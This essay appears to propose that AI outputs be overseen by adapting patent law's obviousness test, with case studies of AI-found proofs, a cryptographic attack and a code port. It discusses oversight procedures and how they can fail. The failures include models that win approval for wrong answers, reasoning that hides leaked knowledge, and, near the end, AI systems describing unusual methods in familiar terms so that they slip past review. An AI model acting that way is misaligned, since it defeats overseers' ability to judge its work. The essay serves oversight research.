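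### Ni's classification of the proposals

Ni sorts the proposals by how far they depart from current law, and finds problems with all of them.

| Approach | Proposal | Ni's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test | Let the skilled person use whatever AI is normal in the field | Gives no steps for measuring what that person could do |
| Keep the test | Make applicants disclose their use of AI | Exposes trade secrets and still leaves the level of skill uncertain |
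| Keep the test | Count only uncreative AI that the prior art already discloses | Conflicts with the "ordinary creativity" of *KSR* |
| Reform the test | Use a team, if necessary one with AI | Differs little from a person who knows several fields |
| Reform the test | Use a machine | Fully automatic invention is still distant, and nobody knows which machine to choose |
| Reform the test | Ask whether someone skilled in AI would have chosen the same algorithm and data | Judges how the inventor worked instead of the invention |
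| Reform the test | Give the skilled person the best available model | Abandons ordinary skill, and the best model at a past date is hard to identify |
| Replace the test | Treat specialised training data as evidence that an invention was not obvious | Lacks a nexus to the invention and rewards companies for hoarding data |
| Replace the test | Give credit for discovering a new problem | AI can help to find problems as well as solve them |

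Ni's objection to machines as inventors may soon be outdated, since it depends on what machines can do. The difficulty of measuring an average AI-assisted practitioner is more lasting and affects most of the list. Models behave differently with different data and settings, people use them with different degrees of skill, and companies rarely publish the details.

For new drugs, Ni would replace the obviousness test with *inventive commercial viability*, which combines technical merit with the prospect of a usable product. The Food and Drug Administration would assess the technical side and the patent office would decide. This may suit drugs, which regulators have to examine anyway. It is less useful to an overseer, because knowing that a method would sell doesn't establish whether it is sound.

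An organisation that oversees AI can avoid much of the measurement problem because it knows which tools its staff have and can watch them use those tools on a real task.

### What the courts and the patent office have done

The Federal Circuit came closest to addressing the question in *AliveCor v. Apple*. On 7 March 2025, it ruled that three patents on detecting irregular heartbeats were obvious, which kept a trade agency from banning imports of some Apple Watches (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Escapes Watch Ban as Court Nixes Heart-Monitor Patents*, 2025).

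*AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, reproduced on FindLaw, concerns a watch that follows the wearer's pulse with a light sensor and, if the pulse looks irregular, prompts the wearer to record the heart's electrical activity. Some of AliveCor's patent claims added machine learning to detect the irregularity, but none required a particular algorithm. A 1997 paper had used machine learning to classify electrical recordings of the heart, and a 2012 paper had used it to reduce false alarms in intensive care. AliveCor asked the court to limit each paper to the use it described. The court refused because a skilled person would have seen that machine learning could also help with the light sensor's data.

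Ni reads *AliveCor* as support for a skilled person who can use any published machine-learning algorithm, even outside its original purpose. That reading is generous, because machine learning was a feature of the patented watch and the dispute was about whether including it was obvious. Using an AI system to design a watch raises a different question.

The court also accepted an expert on heart conditions who had no experience with complex machine-learning algorithms, because the claims mentioned machine learning only in general terms. An overseer can likewise be qualified to approve the general idea of using machine learning but not a particular algorithm.

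The patent office has asked for advice. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited answers to questions such as these:

- Does the "person" of ordinary skill have to be human?
- How should the office decide which AI tools are in common use in a field?
- Does it still make sense to exclude prior art from distant fields, when AI can search all of them?
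- How can a skilled person reasonably expect success from a tool whose results vary at random?
- How does AI affect the amount of experimentation that a patent may leave to its readers?

Earlier consultations had produced no consensus. Many people told the USPTO that widespread AI would raise the level of skill, while others said that machines are not persons and should not affect it. Some wanted the office to treat any AI contribution as obvious, and others thought that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be judged obvious.

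Officials have since said that the office's own generative AI tools apply the conventional standard. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that the office writes this requirement into the tools' specifications and continues to watch the case law. An American examiner may therefore use AI to judge what a person without a wide-ranging AI tool would have found obvious.

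### What a rising standard does to oversight

If the skilled person in patent law's obviousness test has AI tools, more inventions are obvious and inventors get fewer patents. Similarly, an oversight panel with a good AI assistant flags fewer methods, because it will think of more approaches beforehand and find fewer methods unexpected. Fewer flags are the right outcome only if the assistant has also made the panel better at judging those approaches.

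Suppose three doctors use an AI assistant to list possible treatments for a patient. It suggests an unusual combination of two drugs, and they add it to the list. The hospital's main AI system then recommends the same combination. The combination counts as expected because it is on the doctors' list, but none of them thought of it or could explain why it is safe. If the assistant and the main system are copies of one model, such matches will be common.

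Some tools help people understand more. A structural engineer with a simulation program can judge bridges too complicated to analyse by hand, and can vary the load to see where a design fails. Other tools mainly supply answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers from models that had learned to win their approval, so an overseer's growing confidence is not evidence that they understand more.

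A panel can learn which effect its tools have by making one list before using them and another afterwards. A method that appears only on the second list is within the assisted panel's reach, but the members should still show that they recognize it. They could take the recognition test with their usual tools, excluding the system under review, as long as the tools miss some of the planted faults. Finding those faults would show that the overseers contribute something beyond what the tools provide.

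The USPTO's question about experimentation points to a further risk. A skilled person with AI can fill more gaps in a patent, so an inventor could explain less and still satisfy the enablement rule. Similarly, an organisation that assumes AI assistance throughout will treat more methods as obvious and accept thinner explanations of them. It will therefore flag fewer methods, even if nobody understands them any better.

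### Asking an archived model

A court could ask a model that existed at the time for a solution, instead of imagining what an AI-assisted practitioner would have proposed. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, explores how this might work at the European Patent Office. An examiner would define the objective technical problem as usual, then put it to a language model released before the patent application's relevant date. If the model proposed the claimed solution, the solution might be obvious. For applications from September 2023 onwards, the examiner could use Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and keep. Ni cites an American proposal for the US patent office to maintain its own models, indexed by month or even by day.

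Gierse and colleagues describe a range of positions on such evidence. A strict lawyer would exclude it, because an answer that a model could have given is no more part of the prior art than a paper that someone could have written. At the other extreme, the patent office would treat the model as one of the skilled person's standard tools. In between, a party could submit the model's answers like an expert's opinion, but would have to argue that a skilled person would have consulted the model. This middle position is the most reasonable because it leaves room to challenge a bad experiment.

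European appeal boards have been sceptical so far. According to Gierse and colleagues, decisions T 1193/23 and T 206/22 held that answers from models such as ChatGPT do not show how a skilled person would have understood something. The answers depend on the context, nobody outside the developer knows what the training data contains, and that data may include material from after the relevant date. Using a model archived before that date would solve only the last of these problems.

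#### How many answers are enough?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose that a model proposes the claimed solution once in every hundred attempts on average. The chance of seeing it at least once depends on how often someone asks:

| Number of attempts | Chance that the solution appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
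| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If a solution counted as obvious after appearing once, a challenger could make almost anything the model can produce look obvious by running it enough times. A court could require the solution to appear in, say, 10% of attempts, but it would have to justify that figure and would need many attempts to measure the rate. If the true rate were 10%, the solution would typically appear in 4 to 16 of a hundred attempts.

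How often a solution appears also depends on the model's settings. For example, *temperature* controls how often the model departs from its most likely words. A solution that appears in a third of the answers at a higher temperature might appear in nearly all of them, or none of them, at a low one. Each side in a patent dispute would look for the settings that helped its case. Someone would also have to check the answers, because a model may name the right solution but give false details or too little detail to make it work.

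*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on economic data and found that their working knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the cutoff dates their developers gave. An archived model may therefore have missed prior art that the skilled person would know. In one of Jia's tests, storing a model's numbers in a different format made an important result unstable, so an archive would have to preserve how people ran each model as well as the model itself.

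Hindsight can also return through the question, because the wording of the objective technical problem depends on the invention. Gierse and colleagues note that an archived model would therefore have to answer a question that nobody could have asked at the time. Overseers can avoid this by giving the original task to a separate model before they see the main system's answer.

None of this would make a language model a person of ordinary skill. It is trained on far more text than any practitioner has read, and may still fail at something a trainee finds easy. If it produces a solution in 1% of its attempts, the share of practitioners who would have proposed that solution may be higher or lower.

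### Telling a model to forget

A simpler approach would be to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on forecasts by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably learned the outcomes, while the others had happened afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023.

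If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have forecast both groups of events about equally well. It closed only 48% of the gap in performance. The remaining gap suggests that the models kept using outcomes they were supposed to ignore. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because famous events have a stronger effect on models during training.

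The earlier events might have been easier to forecast. Li and colleagues checked this with questions about late 2024, which fell within the training period of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but not of another, GPT-5.1. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events outside both models' training periods. This is one comparison between two models, but leaked knowledge explains it much better than easier questions do.

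Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once they had the instruction. Models trained to reason had a larger gap than the others (0.097 versus 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't refer to later events. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the models were following the instruction.

Mentioning a date may even lead a model to use knowledge it should ignore. Jia showed models economic figures from past months, with or without the date, and asked them to predict markets. All six models from the 2026 generation became relatively more pessimistic about crisis months when they saw the date. When Jia gave the figures a false date, the pessimism tended to match that date rather than the real one.

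These results resemble those of Fischhoff, whose students also failed to ignore an outcome when he asked them to. The results cast doubt on any current model's assessment of an old invention. Perritt, for example, had Claude assess whether William Shockley's ideas for the transistor were obvious. Claude had learned about transistors in training, so hindsight could have affected its answer. For the same reason, an overseer should not ask the AI system that produced a solution whether competent people would have thought of it.

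### AI systems as patent examiners

A model could also judge obviousness directly, as an examiner does, instead of trying to find the solution. In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the official correspondence on 480 American patents and had ten models write the examiner's decisions. The highest accuracy was 52.8%. About 45% of the real decisions were allowances, so a program that allowed every application would have done nearly as well.

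The models rejected applications too often, wrongly alleging obviousness at a rate of 47.6% and missing it at a rate of only 7.6%. When an application deserved to succeed, they often cited a conflict with the prior art that did not exist. Their decisions were still well written. Another AI model gave GPT-5-mini's decisions, made with the relevant documents supplied, an average of 7.8 out of 10 for clarity and 3.1 for soundness. GPT-5-mini did far better when arguing for the applicant, with an overall score of 9.2 for its replies to examiners.

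Wang and colleagues tested small models and models from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current systems may do much better. Perritt thinks Claude already assesses obviousness nearly as well as an examiner, but a few worked examples are weaker evidence than the 480 cases Wang and colleagues used. The direction of the error still matters for automated oversight, because an AI examiner that judges too many methods obvious will treat unusual ones as ordinary and raise too few flags. Hindsight has the same effect on people.

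#### How much depends on the examiner

A patent office normally assigns each application to one examiner, more or less at random within a technical field. Some examiners grant far more patents than others, but nobody can see how a different examiner would have decided the same application. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, simulated this comparison by giving 100 appeal cases to 14 AI examiners. All ran on the same model but had different instructions on matters such as strictness, seniority and how readily to combine earlier documents.

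The most lenient type of examiner allowed 99.5% of the applications, with or without amendments, while the strictest allowed 7.0%. Neutral examiners allowed 41.6%, and raising their strictness alone reduced this to 8.0%. No other single trait changed the figure by more than about seven points. Examiners disagreed most over obviousness, where disagreement reached 71% of the possible maximum, compared with 37% for the rules on how a patent describes the invention.

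This spread does not measure how much one examiner's decisions vary from run to run. Jang and colleagues built in the direction of the effect by telling the strict examiners to resolve doubts by rejecting, and they deliberately chose many borderline cases. Their finding was the size of the effect. In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one simulated examiner agreed with the real appeal decision, but a group that ranges from 7% to 99.5% will include someone who agrees with almost any decision.

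The experiment is most useful as a warning against relying on a single verdict. An AI judge's answer on whether a method was obvious may depend mainly on one line in its instructions. Even a description of the working environment can matter. When Jang and colleagues told the examiners about quality audits and the career consequences of mistakes, the share of applications allowed by the moderate examiners fell by 13 to 21 percentage points. An organisation should therefore try several reasonable sets of instructions and record how far the verdicts differ. If the verdicts split, it should treat the method as unexpected and test recognition.

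### Move 37 and models of human play

Games allow a more exact approach because they leave large records of moves by people of known ability. Google DeepMind first trained part of AlphaGo to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from human games of Go. For each position, this part estimated the probability that a human would play each legal move. It gave AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

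Such a model measures how unexpected a move is. If a human plays a move with probability *p*, its *surprisal* is −log₂ *p* bits. Each extra bit halves the probability. If ten players choose independently, the chance that at least one plays the move is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Probability that one player chooses the move | Surprisal | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 99.9% |
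| 10% | 3.3 bits | 65% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 10% |
| 0.01% (move 37) | 13.3 bits | 0.1% |

An organisation could set a threshold on this scale and call anything above it unexpected. It would have to apply the threshold to single decisions, because a long plan looks improbable as a whole even when every move in it is ordinary. Twenty moves in a row that each have a probability of 50%, for example, have a joint probability of about one in a million.

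The model can also represent a chosen level of skill. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a set of chess programs trained to predict the moves of players in different rating bands. Each program is most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. This is as close as anyone has come to measuring a person of ordinary skill, since the skill level and the period of the games are explicit. The period matters because professional Go players adopted some of AlphaGo's ideas after 2016. A model trained on later Go games would probably assign similar moves a higher probability.

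#### Why the number says nothing about recognition

A move is not good just because a human is very unlikely to play it. When AlphaGo played move 37, about 325 points on the board were empty. If 300 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a human's choice, a human would play one of those 300 moves about 3% of the time, and most of them would be mistakes.

A move's probability also doesn't measure whether people can follow the move once they see it. A careless slip, a startling sacrifice and move 37 could all have the same probability. Any good player would recognize the slip as bad at once and might understand the sacrifice as soon as the opponent replied, but experts didn't understand move 37 until after the game. Highly probable moves can also be poorly understood, since many amateurs play standard openings from memory without knowing why the moves are good.

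The model cannot tell these cases apart because it learns only what people play, and they choose their moves before anyone explains a better one. To predict whether people would recognize a good move once it was explained, a model would need records of people judging moves that had been explained to them, including bad moves with persuasive explanations. Schut and colleagues collected similar records when they taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, but from only four people.

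#### Beyond games

Most work that overseers review has no list of legal moves. An engineer can describe one database design in thousands of ways, so the probability of a particular wording is a poor guide to the probability of the design. To estimate that, an organisation would have to collect many proposals, group them by method and count how often each method appears.

Showing that a method is rare would require many proposals. If none of 1,000 independent proposals uses a method, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the method's true rate is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 proposals without a match, which is more than any panel can write.

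A language model could estimate which methods practitioners would propose, but it would be a poor substitute for Maia. Developers train language models on human writing, then train them further to give better answers, so their proposals are not a fair sample of what practitioners would suggest. An organisation could check for this by comparing a model's proposals with those of its own staff on a few dozen tasks. If the model often proposes methods that the staff never do, its estimates will overstate how expected the AI system's methods are.

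## A flagging procedure built from the patent tests, tried on cases

No one seems to have published a proposal to use patent law's obviousness test as a standard for overseeing AI. Ni and other legal writers ask instead how AI should change patent law. The procedure below is therefore new. Courts and experimenters have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

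### The procedure

The aim is to decide when to *flag* a solution, which means formally finding that its method exceeds what its overseers can recognize.

1. Someone who has not seen the solution writes down the problem and what would count as success. The organisation sets the overseers' minimum qualifications and decides which AI tools they may use.
2. The overseers record the approaches they would try before they see the AI's answer.
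3. The organisation reveals the AI's method, and someone outside the panel compares it with the recorded approaches. A method that matches one of them goes to ordinary review. All other methods go to step 4, along with a random sample of the matches and any solution too long for the panel to read.
4. The overseers take the recognition test on the solution itself. If they fail, the organisation flags the solution.
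5. The panel weighs the historical evidence, such as earlier failures, experts' recorded predictions and published work that contains the same idea.
6. People who did not work on the solution check its result, using tests that the AI system did not write.
7. The panel decides what to do:

| Do the overseers recognize the method? | Independent check of the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Finds no fault | Approve |
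| No | Finds no fault and covers everything that matters | Approve on the result check alone |
| No | Finds no fault but covers only part of what matters | Hold |
| Yes or no | Finds a serious fault | Reject |

If a panel approves a solution on the result check alone, the approval covers only the claim that was checked. The panel could accept a theorem on this basis without trusting the same method on the next problem. If the panel puts a solution on hold, nobody may act on it until a better explanation, a better-qualified panel or a fuller check becomes available.

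The historical evidence in step 5 mostly shows whether a method was unexpected, so it cannot replace the recognition test. But if competent people failed for years with the same data, a method that seemed to match a recorded approach may not match it closely enough, and should go through the recognition test after all.

If checking the result takes little effort, a panel can do it earlier, since a failure would end the case. The overseers taking the recognition test should not learn the outcome, because knowing that an answer is right makes the reasoning behind it look better.

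### Who has to prove what

In American patent law, the burden of proof falls on whoever says the invention is obvious.

| Where the question arises | Who must prove obviousness | How strong the proof must be |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of an application | The examiner | More likely than not |
| Review of a granted patent by the patent office's appeal board | The challenger | More likely than not |
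| A court case about a granted patent | The challenger | Clear and convincing evidence |

The examiner has to make an initial case, which the applicant can then answer. Manatt's *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI* notes that the examiner's case must rest on specific facts.

In all three settings, the inventor wins on obviousness unless someone makes a good enough case against the invention. This makes sense for patents, because few people would invest in a right that a weak argument could take away.

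By default, the people who want to use an AI solution, its *sponsors*, should have to show either that competent overseers recognize the method or that an independent check covers the result. Overseers who cannot follow a method can rarely prove that it is unsound, so if the burden of proof were on them, the least intelligible methods would be the easiest to get approved. Patent law already places a similar burden on applicants when skilled people doubt their inventions, as with Newman's energy machine.

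The strength of proof required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that approving a sound solution brings a benefit *B*, approving an unsound one causes a loss *L*, and holding the solution brings neither benefit nor loss. If the panel thinks the solution is sound with probability *p*, approval is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must exceed *L* / (*L* + *B*).

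- If the loss equals the benefit, the panel needs to be more than 50% confident, which is the appeal board's standard.
- If the loss is three times the benefit, it needs more than 75%.
- If the loss is 99 times the benefit, it needs more than 99%.

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and holding back a useful solution means losing some of its benefits, which lowers the threshold. The calculation still shows why a change to a website and a change to a hospital's drug doses need different standards of proof.

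After a panel approves a solution, later reviewers should presume the panel was right about the claims it tested, but not about any others. New evidence should reopen the question, much as American jurors may give more weight to prior art that the patent examiner never saw.

### Who would object

A competitor facing a patent lawsuit has a strong motive to search for prior art. Inventors have an equally strong motive to show that their inventions were surprising, because this helps them keep their patents. The sponsors of an AI solution, however, benefit from making its method look ordinary, because they then get approval sooner. The people most likely to know about failed attempts and experts' doubts may therefore have no reason to mention them.

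An organisation would have to create a challenger whose job is to argue that the panel does not recognize the method or that the result check has a gap. There are three plausible candidates:

- Internal reviewers have access to the details, but their careers may depend on the sponsors. They should report to someone else.
- Outside experts are more independent, and an organisation can pay them a reward for each fault they find. They need access to the solution, which a company may want to keep secret.
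- A second AI model is cheap and fast, but it may share the first model's blind spots or mislead the panel.

An organisation should pay challengers only for faults that someone else confirms. Otherwise, challengers could earn money by raising hundreds of weak objections. Planted faults would also help, because a challenger who finds none of them is probably not looking very hard.

A challenger should only have to identify a specific doubt, such as an untested condition or a step nobody on the panel can explain. The sponsors must then answer it. This resembles the exchange between a patent examiner and an applicant, but here a doubt nobody can resolve counts against approval.

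### What two tests catch and miss

Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 AI solutions, of which 30 use methods that its overseers cannot recognise. The first screen, which compares methods with recorded approaches, catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That gives 24 true and 97 false provisional flags. Only about one flag in five is correct, because recognisable methods are much more common.

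The 121 solutions then go to the recognition test. Suppose that it catches 90% of the unrecognizable methods it receives and wrongly fails 10% of the others. Rounded to whole solutions, the results are:

| Stage | Unrecognizable methods | Recognizable methods | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 30 | 970 | – |
| Provisional flags from the first screen | 24 | 97 | 20% |
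| Final flags from the recognition test | 22 | 10 | 69% |

The second test removes most of the false flags, but it runs only on methods that the first screen flags. The first screen misses six of the 30 unrecognizable methods, so even a perfect recognition test would leave those six unflagged. The second test also passes two of the other 24, so eight of the 30 go through without a flag.

The organisation could set the first screen to flag more methods. If the screen caught 95% of the unrecognizable methods but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, the total number missed would fall from eight to about four, and the number of recognition tests would rise from 121 to about 320. The organisation would probably miss more if it instead waited until overseers had seen a method to ask them whether it was obvious. If hindsight halved the first screen's catch rate to 40%, that screen alone would miss 18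 of the 30.

A random sample of the unflagged solutions can show whether the first screen is failing. If the organisation gives the recognition test to 100 of the 879 solutions that the screen passed, it has about a 48% chance of catching at least one of the six missed methods. About ten recognizable methods will also fail the test by mistake, so the organisation will need to retest the failures before concluding that the screen is at fault.

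Retesting makes a wrong pass more likely. If a panel has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unrecognizable method on each attempt, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts. A panel that asks for a better explanation should therefore face new questions, and the organisation should limit how often the panel can try again.

These figures hold only if a method's chance of passing one test does not depend on whether it passes the other. But a method that looks familiar but isn't may pass both for that reason, so the true number of misses could be higher.

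### The Jacobian counterexample

For the Jacobian conjecture, the panel could define the problem exactly, since the conjecture is either true or false. The map was unexpected, and on the day after Alpöge published it, few people could have explained why it worked. But the result was easy to check, and Roytburg reports that people had verified it by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program separate from Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

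On 20 July, the procedure would therefore have approved the counterexample on the result check alone. Tao's account appeared within two days, and a panel that had studied it might then have passed the recognition test. The conjecture was false either way, so whether the panel could pass matters only for what people do next. Someone adapting the idea to the unsolved two-variable case, for example, would need to understand why the map works.

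### The Riemann proof

The procedure would also have approved the Riemann proof based on the result check alone. Nobody could follow its 17 million lines, but the machine check covered the theorem's full statement. Sutherland records that one independently written checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected them.

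Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects to treating such a check as knowledge. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because a sceptic does not know a result until they have studied it and convinced themselves. That is a good reason to keep the flag on the Riemann proof but a weaker reason to withhold approval, since, unlike an expert's opinion, the check can be repeated by anyone with a large enough computer.

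A more practical danger is checking a proof of the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles in Lean but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

In real results, too, a check can cover something other than the main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A panel that accepted "the Lean code compiles" as its result check would have approved about 13% of these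 theorems based on code that checks something else. Step 6 should therefore record the exact claim that the check covers.

People may also be unable to read the statement. Buzzard describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the exceptional groups. The working proof is good evidence that these definitions are right, because a wrong one would probably have broken it. Still, a panel should ask someone to read the definitions before it relies on the result check alone.

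### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to resist future quantum computers. HAWK starts with a highly regular *lattice*, a grid of points in many dimensions, and disguises it. An attacker has to undo the disguise to forge signatures.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that the problem would be much easier for an attacker who knew a nontrivial *automorphism*, a hidden symmetry of the lattice. The attacker could then reduce the problem to a lattice of at most half the size. The two researchers did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

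Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a cryptographic weakness. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person running the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice. One copy of the model had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

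The attack lowers the estimated cost of finding a key, according to Anthropic and to Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*:

| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimate | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack on HAWK-256 takes about 67 million times less computation than previously estimated, and anyone can test it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program needs about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and confirms that HAWK's official software accepts the signature. The two larger versions are still impractical to attack, so their figures depend on a mathematical argument that nobody can test by running the attack.

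#### Was the method unexpected?

A panel of lattice experts who had read the 2025 paper would probably have listed "find a hidden symmetry" among their approaches. Whether that matches the AI's method depends on how specific a match has to be. Nobody had named the symmetry the model used, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent said that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. They may be right, but both said this after seeing the answer.

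Near-simultaneous work is also hard to interpret here. Ducas noted that a person reached similar results later the same week, but that person may have known by then that an attack existed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. This shows what another capable model could do, but it doesn't establish what competent people would have proposed. The safest course would have been to treat the method as unexpected and go on to the recognition test.

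#### What the panel would have decided

The outcome depends on who sits on the panel. Someone with the background of Anthropic's operator might have failed the recognition test. The procedure would then have approved the claim about HAWK-256 on the result check alone and held the claims about the larger versions. HAWK's designers, however, could follow the argument. They confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

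This was less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June, which gave them at least four weeks to study it. They also knew the subject better than almost anyone and had every reason to find a mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a neutral reviewer's would be.

Anthropic published another result the same day that would have been harder to approve. Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. An attacker would need the cipher to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run the whole attack. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and the procedure would have held the result for that month.

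The AES work also shows why a panel should not rely on a model's list of approaches in step 2. At first, the model responded that improving on the known attacks was impossible, so a list from that attempt would have been almost useless. It began to look for new ideas only after a researcher told it that models give up too easily on such problems.

The result check is still necessary when experts recognize the method. An earlier attack on HAWK, designed by people, was supposed to run in polynomial time, so its running time would grow fairly slowly as keys get longer. That claim depended on four plausible assumptions, and nobody had implemented the attack. *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) did so and found that the attack was far slower than its designers had said and that one of the assumptions was wrong. Experts who had only read the argument might have approved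 it.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program for building and running JavaScript applications. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year.

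Sumner wanted Rust code that closely followed the Zig original, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. A panel would have listed this ordinary method, and a competent programmer could follow almost any page of the result, so an obviousness test alone would have passed the work.

But the change added more than a million lines. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The length rule in step 3 exists for such cases.

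Sumner relied on several checks instead of reading everything:

- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
- Bun's existing tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks on one of its platforms. They were written in another language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Sumner confirmed that they were really running.
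- Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

The reviewers caught real faults, including code that freed memory while another part of the program was still using it. All the tests passed before Sumner accepted the change, yet 19 known faults got through, so the tests did not cover everything that mattered. The port may well have been worthwhile anyway, since the new version also fixed 128 old faults.

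Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an *assert* command, which checks a condition, always runs the instructions inside it. The Rust command that replaced it is left out of the finished product, along with everything inside it. One such command contained an instruction to update a list of files, so the list stopped updating for users but still updated in the programmers' test versions. The new line looked like a faithful translation, which may be why it didn't attract attention.

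The procedure would have let Sumner add the new code to the development version but held back the general release. Sumner did much the same. After accepting the change, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review, tested parts of the program with billions of automatically generated inputs and offered users a trial version. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, also put the new version into its programming tool, Claude Code, before the general release. Releasing a program in stages is reasonable when its makers can repair faults later, but it would be a poor way to approve software for a pacemaker.

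### Objections

#### Cost

Steps 1 and 2 take time even when the AI's method turns out to be ordinary. In the example of 1,000 solutions, suppose that three overseers each spend an hour per solution recording their approaches and a day on every recognition test. The lists would take 375 working days and the 121 tests another 363, for a total of 738. That is still a lot of work, although the first screen saves about three-quarters of the 3,000 days needed to test every solution.

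Most organisations should therefore keep the full procedure for serious decisions where the result has no easy, complete check, and apply it to only a sample of the rest. Checking can also take a lot of work without this procedure. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES attack and write it up, though no formal rules required it.

#### Delay

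Delaying a good solution for review can do harm. If an AI system finds a way to stop a cyberattack already under way, a panel that takes three days to meet is too slow to help. The best way to handle this is to require the full procedure only for actions that people cannot undo, and to let them act provisionally otherwise. A company could let the system disconnect a server at once but require approval before it deletes any data.

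This does not help with urgent, irreversible decisions, such as some medical ones. For those, the organisation has to decide in advance which kinds of action the system may take, and test the system on past or simulated cases. The panel would then be judging a general policy, which is harder to check than a single solution.

#### Volume

An organisation whose AI systems produce a million lines of code a week cannot run even the first screen on all of it. It can read a random sample, but a sample is better for measuring common faults than for finding rare ones. If Bun's 19 faults had been in 19 different files out of the original 1,448, a random tenth of the files would have had an 87% chance of including at least one fault, and would have contained about two on average. Even if the reader had noticed both, about 17 would have stayed in the program.

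Sampling works better when combined with automatic tests and planted faults of kinds that have proved dangerous. For Bun, those would include lines that look identical in both languages. But if a single undetected fault could be disastrous, the only good answer may be to let AI systems write no more than people and reliable checks can cover.

#### Unusual methods in familiar terms

If an AI system describes an unusual method in ordinary language, the description might match a recorded approach, and the solution would then skip the recognition test. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers reward a system for getting solutions approved quickly, training will favour descriptions that raise few questions.

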